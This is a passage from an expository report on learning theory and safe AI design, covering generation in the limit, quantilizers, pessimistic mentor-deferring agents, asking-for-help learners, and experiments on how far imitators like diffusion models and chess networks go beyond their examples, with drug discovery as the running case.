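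This is consistent with the result about the tightest box, because the difficulty lies in ruling points out. Suppose the true category is the square from 0 to 1 on both axes, and all the negative examples lie on the line x + y = 3, with x between 1 and 2. Consider a new point on that line, (1.4, 1.6). The rectangle from the origin to this point contains the whole square and no other point on the line. Unless this exact point has come up before, the rectangle fits all the examples, so the learner can't rule out that the point is positive. The same is true of practically every new point on the line, however many the learner has seen. A system that builds only what it is sure about doesn't need to identify negatives reliably, so Kivinen's result on rectangles matters little for it. A filter that has to classify every proposal may leave many cases unresolved.

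Learning is even harder when later cases come from a different source than the training cases, as they would in a search for a new type of drug. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) studies learners that may abstain in this setting. It shows that an efficient method for learning conjunctions would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules that join several conjunctions with "or", so such a method probably doesn't exist.

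### Producing new members of an unknown category

A machine that has to make a drug only needs to come up with a good molecule, not classify every possible one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied the corresponding problem for text in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a language as any infinite set of strings of symbols, and infinite sets of numbers work equally well as examples.

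An opponent picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must name another string in the language that hasn't appeared yet. It can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it isn't told which candidate is the true one or whether its answers were right. It succeeds, or *generates in the limit*, if all its answers are right after some finite number of steps.

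An algorithm that adopts the first candidate that fits and keeps it until an example contradicts it fails if an early candidate is too broad. If the list begins with "all positive whole numbers" and the correct concept is "multiples of 4", no example will contradict the first candidate, and the algorithm may keep naming odd numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does the following at step t:

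1. Take the first t candidates on the list and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Of those that remain, keep each one that lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list.
3. Choose the last candidate kept, and name its earliest string that neither side has used.

Suppose the list is all positive whole numbers, even numbers, multiples of 4 and multiples of 8, and the truth is multiples of 4.

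| Step | Number shown | Candidates that fit so far | Candidate chosen | Number named | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | all numbers | all numbers | 1 | no |
| 2 | 8 | all numbers, evens | evens | 2 | no |
| 3 | 24 | all numbers, evens, multiples of 4 | multiples of 4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 40 | all four | multiples of 8 | 32 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | all numbers, evens, multiples of 4 | multiples of 4 | 12 | yes |

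At step 4, the algorithm chooses a set narrower than the true set. This does no harm, because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4.

The same thing happens in general. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language on the list, and any that doesn't contain all of it lacks some string that the opponent must eventually show. Once those candidates have been eliminated, every earlier candidate that remains contains the true language, so the algorithm keeps the true language in the second step. Any candidate the algorithm chooses from further down the list must then be contained in the true language. From that point on, every string in the chosen candidate is valid, so a system could search it for the most useful string without risk of picking an invalid one.

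Checking whether one infinite set lies inside another could take forever, so the practical version compares only the first m strings of each and increases m as it runs. The algorithm also stores every example it sees. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies the case where it can't store them all.

*Identifying* the language is much harder. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that it is impossible in general, and by 1980 Dana Angluin had worked out exactly which families of languages allow it. Suppose the first candidate is all positive whole numbers, and each of the others contains the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of two, for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The opponent shows only powers of two until the learner guesses "powers of two", which it must eventually do because that might be the true language. The opponent then shows a 3 and returns to powers of two until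 the learner guesses "1 to 3 and the powers of two", then adds a 5, and continues in this way. The opponent eventually shows every positive whole number, so the true language is the first candidate and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often. A generator could have named powers of two that hadn't been shown yet, since they belong to every candidate.

A guarantee that holds only "in the limit" is weak for finding a safe cure, because the algorithm cannot detect when it has made its last mistake. It made two mistakes in the table, and with a longer list it could make any number. When the output is a drug, each mistake is a false acceptance.

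With a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that an algorithm can do better by naming only strings that belong to every candidate that still fits the examples. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many strings in common. Let m be the largest number of strings that any such group shares. After m + 1 different examples, the remaining candidates all contain those examples, so they share more than m strings and must therefore share infinitely many. The algorithm can then name new strings forever without a mistake. In the table's family, all four candidates share the multiples of 8, so the algorithm could start before seeing any examples.

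This applies the unanimity rule in Rivest and Sloan's method to making things. With an infinite list of candidates, the rule can exclude every new output. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each candidate is an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus any finite set of stray numbers. Every example so far might be a stray, so no new number ever belongs to all the candidates that fit. A less cautious generator can take the two largest examples and add the gap between them to the larger. Because there are only finitely many strays, the two largest examples will eventually both belong to the progression, and from then on every answer will be valid. But the generator is still guessing, because the examples never show whether that point has been reached.

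Designers also can't always calculate a safe waiting time, meaning a number of examples, fixed for each language, after which all answers are valid whatever order the examples come in. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju proved that no algorithm limited to checking membership can guarantee this for every infinite list of languages. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) contrasts their result with generation in the limit.

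### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may end up producing only a small part of what is valid, because it keeps moving to narrower candidates to be sure of ending up inside the true language. In the family with the powers of two, suppose the truth is all positive whole numbers and the opponent counts 1, 2, 3 and so on. From the second step onwards, the algorithm's choice at step t is "1 to t and the powers of two". The opponent has already used everything up to t, so the algorithm names 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Every answer is valid, but only nine of them fall among the first 1,000 numbers, and the proportion shrinks towards zero as the range grows. In the report's terms, the algorithm has stopped making false acceptances by rejecting nearly everything new.

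Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could avoid both errors completely. They draw the examples at random from the true language and say that a generator has *breadth* if it can eventually produce every valid string it hasn't seen. For any family in which identification is impossible, they proved that no generator can have both breadth and validity if it is possible to compute whether a given string is among its possible outputs. This condition holds for models that write text one piece at a time, as today's language models do. If such a generator had both properties, an observer could identify the language by comparing the generator's possible outputs with each candidate on longer and longer lists of strings, and settling on the first candidate that kept matching.

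If designers give up breadth, the probability of an invalid output falls exponentially with the number of examples. Giving up only a little breadth doesn't help much. Kalavasis and colleagues also found the same impossibility for generators that may miss a finite number of valid strings but must eventually stop changing. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju reached a similar negative result for an algorithm that has to list all the remaining valid strings at once.

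Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples make it possible to achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list of candidates. The obvious approach of keeping the first candidate that fits now works, because a candidate that is too broad contains some invalid string, and that string will eventually appear with a negative label. This is encouraging for language models, which people can correct repeatedly, but less so for burritos or drugs, where the negative examples would have to cover every poison.

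A less demanding goal is to produce a fair share of the valid strings. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) measures this share by putting the strings of the true language in a fixed order and counting what fraction of the first N the algorithm ever generates. The *lower density* is the limit inferior of this fraction, which is the lowest value it keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, as N grows. If the fraction swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, the lower density is 0.1. The original algorithm can have a lower density of zero, but Kleinberg and Wei constructed one that also generates in the limit and has a lower density of at least 1/8 on every list of candidates.

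No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent can always take the earliest string that neither side has used, and so claim half of the strings before the algorithm does. This limit therefore does not come from caution. Kleinberg and Wei did not try to get the best constant from their proof, and finding it became the main question of *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

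The family with the powers of two illustrates how a generator can avoid covering only a negligible share of the truth. Suppose it normally names powers of two, but each time the opponent shows a new number that isn't one, it responds with the smallest number that neither side has used. If the truth is all positive whole numbers, this happens infinitely often, and the generator ends up naming at least about half of them. If the truth is "1 to 50 and the powers of two", the opponent has only 44 such numbers to show, so these broader guesses add at most 44 mistakes.

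Kleinberg and Wei found that this back and forth is unavoidable on some lists. They studied algorithms that keep a current guess at the language and, after some point, always guess a set contained in the true language. Such an algorithm can guess the exact language infinitely often, but on some lists it must also keep returning to sets that make up an arbitrarily small part of that language. No fixed degree of narrowness is right for these lists. To achieve breadth, a cautious learner has to widen its guess from time to time and then narrow it again.

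### New, valid and useful

*Breadth* in these theorems is a count of strings, and the count depends on how people order them. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) describes lower density as coverage of the important initial portions of the language, where the order determines which strings are important. An algorithm that names every even number and no odd ones covers half the positive whole numbers, but it never finds a useful number if all the useful ones are odd. Useful drugs are probably a tiny fraction of the harmless molecules, so a generator could have a density of 1/2 and still miss every useful drug.

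Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to allow the output to be steered. Each step comes with a *prompt*, an opening string that the algorithm must complete into a valid new string. Their algorithm still works if every prompt is *robust*, meaning that every candidate on the list contains arbitrarily long completions of it. The algorithm searches its chosen candidate until it finds a string that begins with the prompt, and robustness guarantees that there is one.

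Robustness is harder to assume when the prompt asks for a cure. If the candidates are different standards for what counts as a safe treatment, robustness would mean that every standard, even the strictest, allows infinitely many cures for Parkinson's disease, but nobody knows whether the true standard allows even one.

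## Proofs about what cautious agents can achieve

The theorems about generation treat each output as valid or invalid. Other proofs compare a system with a trusted source, such as the chemists who would otherwise do the work, and set an upper limit on how much more harm the system can cause than the source would. These limits hold even if nobody can describe the harm in advance. But most of them measure danger by how far the system departs from the source, so a new cure may also count as dangerous.

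### Counting bits of unnaturalness

Let p(x) be the probability of option x in the trusted source's base distribution, and r(x) the probability that a new system produces x. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor defines the system's *bits of unnaturalness* as

k = log₂ max r(x)/p(x),

where the maximum is over all options. A system with 0 bits behaves exactly like the source. A system with 3 bits makes some option 8 times as likely as the source does, and no option more than that.

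Her bound takes two steps. By definition, r(x) ≤ 2^k p(x) for every option. Let c(x) be the harm that option x would do, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ r(x)c(x) ≤ 2^k Σ p(x)c(x).

The left side is the system's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the source's expected harm. Each extra bit therefore at most doubles the limit on the system's expected harm. This is true for any c, so it covers ricin, iodine-131 and undiscovered poisons.

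Taylor's example is a nanofactory that can print only some burritos. Suppose 1 in 1,000 burritos from the base distribution is printable, and the system draws from that distribution until it gets one. Each printable burrito becomes 1,000 times as likely as before, an increase of about 10 bits. If the only printable burritos contained dangerous nanomachines, the system would be certain to make one, and the bit count would be enormous because cooks almost never produce such a burrito.

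Taking the largest ratio matters because an average can hide a rare disaster. If a system copies the source 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise builds a device that the source would build once in 10^9 attempts, the device is a million times as likely as it is under the source, so the system has about 20 bits of unnaturalness. A *KL penalty*, which is based on the average of the same logarithm over the system's outputs, would be only about 0.02 bits.

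The largest ratio can also be far too strict, which is the paralysis that Taylor admitted. Suppose burritos vary in 100 independent details, and cooks are equally likely to choose either of two versions of each. A machine that always makes the same 100 choices produces an ordinary burrito, but cooks would make that exact burrito only once in 2^100 attempts. The machine therefore has 100 bits of unnaturalness, and the bound guarantees only that its expected harm is at most about 10^30 times the cooks'. Designers who set a limit of 10 bits would reject the machine.

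Even with a low bit count, the bound limits expected harm but doesn't preserve benefits. Taylor points out that making a single burrito might change the course of history, for better or worse. If half of all burritos do a million units of good and half do a million units of harm, the cooks' effects cancel out on average. A system with one bit of unnaturalness could make only the harmful half. Its expected harm would be twice the cooks', which is within the bound, but no benefit would offset it.

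### Sampling from the best options

A system that always picks the option with the highest score will exploit whatever the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work on a safer method, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's method, the *quantilizer*, ranks the options in a base distribution by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability.

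The quantilizer gives each option it keeps a probability of p(x)/q, where p(x) is the option's probability under the source. It therefore has log₂(1/q) bits of unnaturalness and at most 1/q times the source's expected harm, so at q = 0.01 the expected harm can be up to 100 times the source's. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the source, and as q approaches zero it approaches an agent that picks the highest-scoring option the source could produce.

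No method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a method gave any option x a probability above p(x)/q, the guarantee would fail for a harm that only x causes. The best an agent can do within this limit is to go down the ranking from the top, giving each option the maximum probability until the total reaches 1, as the quantilizer does.

For example, suppose 1 base option in 10^9 is a catastrophe, 1 in 10^6 is a cure, and the score ranks cures above all other harmless options. A quantilizer with q = 10^-6 then picks a catastrophe with probability at most 10^-9/10^-6, or 1 in 1,000. The probability is that high only if every catastrophe scores in the top fraction q, and even then 99.9% of the quantilizer's choices are cures. A system that always picked the highest-scoring option might pick a catastrophe every time.

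Now suppose cures are only 1 in 10^12. The quantilizer is likely to find one only if q is around 10^-12. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-9/10^-12 = 1,000, which is useless because probabilities can't exceed 1.

| Cures in the base distribution | q | Limit on catastrophe | Best possible chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 | 10^-4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10^6 | 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 | near certainty |
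| 1 in 10^12 | 10^-6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^12 | 10^-12 | none | near certainty |

More generally, let g be the base probability of a cure and h the base probability of a catastrophe. Designers who accept a risk of at most t must set q to at least h/t, so the chance of a cure is at most gt/h. This limit depends on how common cures are relative to catastrophes, not on how rare cures are in absolute terms. Designers could therefore raise it by choosing a source that produces cures more often, or by removing catastrophes from the base distribution before quantilizing. If screening cut catastrophes to 1 in 10^15, q = 10^-12 would again limit the risk to 1 in 1,000.

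These limits describe the worst case. If catastrophes happen to score badly, none of them are in the top fraction q, and even a tiny q is safe. But designers who could rely on the score to rank catastrophes low wouldn't need a quantilizer.

The method also depends on the source rarely making mistakes the score misses. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may leave some failures out of the score, but won't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. Drugs with slow side effects could violate this assumption. If 1 in 20 of the molecules chemists propose does harm twenty years later, and the score omits that harm, a q of 0.05 or less gives no protection against it.

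A drug project also involves many decisions, and the bits add up. If a system quantilizes 12 decisions separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular combination of choices 10^12 times as likely as the source would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action affects the state in which the next one is taken. It assumes, roughly, that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. The total expected harm of the 12 decisions would then be at most 10 times the source's, and the extended method can be computed efficiently. The assumption fails when ingredients that are safe separately are deadly in combination.

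### Planning for the worst case

Quantilizers judge an option by how often people would have chosen it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that instead learns how the world works and avoids actions that might turn out badly under some reasonably probable hypothesis. It has a mentor but needs no base distribution.

The agent starts with a large set of *world-models*. Each one gives the probabilities of observations and rewards after any history of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent assigns every model a prior probability and updates it as evidence arrives. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds b. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

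Suppose the agent has four models of what two treatments would do.

| Model | Belief | Reward from old drug | Reward from new molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With b = 0.85, the agent keeps models A and B. The new molecule earns at least 0.8 under both, so the agent chooses it. With b = 0.95, the agent must also keep C, under which the new molecule earns nothing, so the agent chooses the old drug. With b = 0.99, the agent keeps all four models, and both treatments have a worst case of zero.

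When every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, the agent defers to its mentor, who picks the action. It may also defer when the mentor could do much better. To decide, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior from its beliefs and calculates the reward the mentor would earn. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet. Imagine a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Call this the *doom model* for E, and let w(E) be its prior probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

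1 − (1 − b)/w(E),

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life. The mentor may still cause it. The theorem requires the agent's set of models to contain the true one, and E must be an event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to know what E is.

The proof relies on the doom model and the true model making identical predictions until E happens, so no earlier evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. If b is high enough, the agent always keeps the doom model, and any action that would trigger E immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent picks a plan with a better worst case if there is one, and otherwise defers.

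The remaining danger is that a run of misleading evidence lowers the true model's probability, and the doom model's with it, until the agent drops both. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/n of its starting value is at most 1/n, which gives the formula above. For instance, if w(E) is one in a million and the designers want 99.9% assurance, 1 − b must be at most 10^-9.

### The first cure is also unprecedented

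The proof holds whether E is good or bad. For example, the first recovery from Parkinson's disease would also be an unprecedented event, and it has a doom model in which the patient recovers and all reward then stops. With b high enough, the agent will probably never bring about that recovery on its own. Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent by its own worst-case measure, so a cure would have no value in its planning even if its designers wanted one.

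To keep the risk of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, the theorem requires 1 − b to be at most w(catastrophe)/1,000. It no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the cure once 1 − b is at least w(cure). A value of b can therefore meet both conditions, blocking the catastrophe and still allowing the cure, only if the cure's doom model is at most a thousandth as probable as the catastrophe's.

Cohen and Hutter leave the choice of prior open. A common choice halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description. Under this prior, doom models for events with short descriptions have the most weight, so the agent starts to avoid those events first as b rises. A suitable b exists only if the cure takes at least 10 more bits to describe than the catastrophe, since 2^10 is about 1,000.

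There is no reason to expect this. "A person with Parkinson's disease recovers" is a shorter description than "a drug destroys the liver ten years later in people with a certain rare gene." For this pair, any b for which the theorem guarantees protection against the liver damage also blocks the cure. A cure with a long description could also be blocked, since every cure is an instance of broader events. If the agent has never seen a patient regrow dopamine cells, it will avoid any treatment that regrows them, however complex the molecule.

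Even where the theorem doesn't rule out the cure, the agent may still avoid the new molecule because of some other model in which the molecule does harm, as with model C. More trials of other drugs can refute some of those models, but they can't change the ratio between the true model and the cure's doom model.

The theorem exempts steps that the mentor chooses, so the mentor can try a treatment that the agent would avoid. If a doctor gives the first dose and the patient recovers, the reward doesn't stop, which immediately refutes the doom model. The agent can then use the treatment if its other models allow it. This resembles flagging an unusual step for approval, except that the mentor has to choose the action without a proposal from the agent.

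A mentor can also set precedents for whole classes of event. Suppose doctors have given patients several molecules from a library of a million. The event "a molecule from this library enters a patient" then no longer has a doom model. Singling out one untried molecule takes about 20 more bits, so its doom model has roughly a millionth of the weight, and designers could choose a b that allows the molecule. But a poison from the same library would have a doom model of similar weight, so the same b would also allow the poison unless the agent has learned to predict toxicity from the molecules already tried.

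### Doing better than the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic agent's expected reward is, in the long run, at least as high as its mentor's. They also prove that the probability that the agent will defer to the mentor falls to zero over time.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Whatever the value of b, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, and an observer who tracked its choices would eventually be 99% sure that they didn't come from a fair coin. Unlike raising a KL penalty towards the mentor, raising b therefore doesn't make the agent copy its mentor ever more closely. Cohen examined this kind of penalty in later work.

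In this example, the mentor already picks heads half the time, and the agent improves only by picking it more often. A companion result shows that, as b approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take approaches zero, provided a program within the theorem's limits can recognise such actions. If the mentor were a chemist who always chose among the same hundred reactions, the agent would be limited to those reactions too.

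Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that the agent would often beat a human mentor. An agent with almost no pessimism would be close to optimal, and people are not. A more pessimistic agent should therefore still do somewhat better than people, unless performance drops sharply as pessimism rises. They suggest estimating the advantage of a 99% pessimistic agent by asking how often people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. They "hesitantly" answer that this happens very often.

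This argument is fairly persuasive for medical discoveries that can be made from existing records. Hospital records might already show, for example, that an old drug slows Parkinson's disease in patients who took it for something else, even though nobody has noticed. The agent could find this pattern and act on it without doing anything unprecedented. The argument is much less persuasive for a molecule that nobody has made, because no records of its effects exist.

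Stronger performance guarantees conflict with safety. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its performance eventually approaches the best possible, and Cohen and Hutter showed in a separate paper that this rules out safe behavior. Such an agent has to keep trying things, and in a world with traps it can only find out which actions are traps by trying them. The guarantee that the cautious agent will match its mentor also holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes. No one can run the cautious agent as described except with very simple sets of models, although Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its good properties.

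### Asking for help before acting

The worst-case agent gets its safety from pessimism and uses the mentor mainly to set a standard of performance. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on the mentor directly for safety. At each of T steps, it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own.

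An ordinary learning algorithm is designed to keep the *average* regret per step small, which allows the occasional disaster. Plaut and colleagues want both the *total* regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The wrong action adds a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that has asked the mentor about only a hundred sections must guess in nearly all of them. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

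Two assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known family, and that family is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. For some families, the situations must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few hard cases. Second, the mentor's policy allows *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance s apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ls, for some fixed number L.

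The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. When a policy from the list proposes an action, the agent looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor gave that action. If that case is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. The weighting makes mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret and the rate of asking both approach zero. The agent doesn't need to know L or receive feedback on how close it came to disaster.

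The follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds the requirement that the agent do something useful. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe anything in advance that shows which is which. Deciding whether to take an unknown drug with permanent effects is a choice of this sort. No agent can guarantee a good outcome on its own, but an agent with a mentor can ask for help.

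Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their general setting also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, with an average shortfall that approaches zero. This holds even when some actions are irreversible and the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. Avoiding catastrophe doesn't bring high reward in every environment. The result holds because the agent never observes its payoffs, so the same behavior has to meet the guarantee for every payoff function the assumptions allow. In the proof, "catastrophe" can therefore include missing the chance to reach a better state.

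The agent may need help for a very long time. In the follow-up, the bound on the share of steps the agent spends asking for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With 2 features, halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps. With 100 features, it takes about 6 × 10^60 times as many. An agent could do better than the bound in practice, but a molecule and a patient together have far more than 2 relevant features.

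Local generalization also raises the old question of which features matter. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a spot 3 millimetres across on an X-ray is probably about as dangerous as one of 3.1 millimetres. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good description would have to treat the two as very different. The agent needs only a way to tell when a situation is far from earlier ones, not the full description. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that even detecting this is "far from trivial". A detector that missed a small but deadly change to a safe molecule would let the agent proceed without asking.

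### What the mentor has to know

These results also compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor would never have found a cure, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and never find one either. Plaut and colleagues note that Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for worlds with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses. In that setting, the agent's reward can approach the best possible even if the mentor's doesn't, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A chance of 1 in 10^12 would be enough, but the mentor would then take about 10^12 decisions, on average, to demonstrate the crucial step.

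Plaut and colleagues say that anyone who uses AI for high-stakes work should make sure the mentor is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for that work. This condition is hard to meet because the agent asks for help when a situation is unlike earlier ones, so the mentor must be reliable in the cases with the least past experience to draw on.

The mentor only has to know which next step is safe, not whether a new molecule cures Parkinson's disease. Staged testing makes that judgment manageable up to the first human dose. A research team must then choose between giving the dose and waiting, before anyone has seen what the molecule does in a person.

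## Experiments on whether imitators go beyond their examples

The proofs about cautious agents cover systems that are penalized for departing from a trusted source, but they don't show how much such a system can achieve while staying close to it. Researchers have measured this in image generators, game-playing programs and language models. These systems can all start by imitating examples, and people can check their outputs easily, which isn't true of new drugs.

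### New wholes from familiar parts

A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. In training, it learns how to change each pixel of a noisy image to make the image more like the training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and applies many small changes like these.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why a diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only copy its training images, so any originality must come from imperfect learning. At each step, a perfect model would calculate how likely the noisy picture is to have come from each training image, and move the picture toward each one in proportion. Moving toward one image makes that image a more likely source, so the next step moves the picture closer still, until it is an exact copy.

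Kamb and Ganguli's theory relies on two limitations of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. One is *locality*, which means the change to a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The other is *equivariance*, which means the network follows the same rule everywhere, so a patch from the top left of a training image can guide the bottom right of a new one. They proved that when a generator has these limits, each pixel in the finished image has exactly the color at the center of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. Distant parts of the image can match different training images, so the whole is a mosaic that may resemble none of them.

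In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, and patches are 3 pixels by 3. A finished picture can be any arrangement in which each pixel has the majority color of the patch centered on it. A single white pixel on black fails, because the other eight pixels in its patch are black. Horizontal stripes pass if each is at least two pixels thick. If the picture is 32 pixels high and its top edge joins its bottom edge, the two training images allow about 4.9 million patterns of horizontal stripes.

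To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, and animals and vehicles. They fitted one setting, the patch size at each stage of the process, then gave the theory and each network the same starting noise and compared the images. The median r² (the share of variation in one image that the other accounts for) ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the pictures. This is strong evidence for the theory, because it predicts individual images that are far from any training example.

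The patch theory fits less closely for networks with *attention*, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. For one such network, the patch theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the model only copies training images. This network often turned the mosaic into a more coherent object, which the patch theory can't explain.

Locally normal parts can also form a defective whole. The networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the theory produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about 5 pixels across, so one region can turn into a leg without information about the legs elsewhere. A conservative concept that examined only patches would accept the three-legged trousers. A drug plan can fail in the same way if it combines the two ingredients that are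 each safe at 1 gram but not together.

A tighter rule can prevent some of these defects. On faces, one of the networks used each pixel's position, and its outputs best matched a version of the theory that takes patches only from the same position in the training images. Its faces were better structured than the other network's. But a rule that keeps eyes in their usual place also excludes any useful rearrangement.

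### Outplaying the players in the examples

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether an imitator can be better than everyone it imitates. They trained networks similar to language models to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The networks never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength.

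The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less likely options. At temperature 1, a model that has learned perfectly picks each move as often as the players would, while near zero it almost always picks the most likely move.

Low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose three players each blunder in a third of all positions, and no two blunder in the same position. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator of the group also blunders a third of the time. Near temperature 0, it always plays the move that two of the three would choose, so it never blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their idealized setting, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its experts, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

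For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect such uneven gains if the network improved mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its examples. They found less variety in the stronger group's moves, although they could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endings. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. A majority vote among players also can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

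Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find novel solutions beyond human experts. Many players would have made each individual move, but the complete game can still be extremely unusual. If the favorite move in each position has a probability of 1/2, a sequence of 40 favorites has a probability of about 1 in a trillion. A medical system built this way might make better decisions than any single doctor whose records it learned from, but it would choose among treatments that doctors already favor.

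### The price of a surprising move

A system that can pick only popular moves will miss any good move that people rarely consider. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played such a move, move 37, in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and won the game. According to its developers, AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

A KL penalty puts a price on choices like this. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give a player the adjusted score

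U = u − λ Σ π(a) log (π(a)/τ(a)),

where τ(a) is the base probability of move a, π(a) is the probability with which the system plays it, and u is the system's expected reward. The sum is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the system's choices depart from the base distribution. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits, and λ is the price of one bit. A large λ keeps the system close to human play, and with λ at zero it only maximizes reward.

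If a system always plays a move whose base probability is 1 in 10,000, the divergence sum has a single term and equals log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The unnaturalness is also 13.3 bits, because the average and largest log ratios are the same when only one outcome is possible.

Whether the system accepts this penalty depends on how much better the move is. The adjusted score is highest when the system multiplies each base probability by 2^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose move 37 gives a 60% chance of winning and every other move gives 50%. If the penalty is 1 percentage point per bit, the system plays move 37 about 9% of the time. If the penalty is half a point per bit, it plays the move about 99% of the time.

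A blunder as rare as a useful new move carries the same 13.3-bit penalty, so the system has to rely on its estimates of reward to tell them apart. It also matters whether designers limit the penalty on each move or the average over a game, since an average can hide one move with a large penalty, just as it can hide a rare disaster.

### Search held near human play

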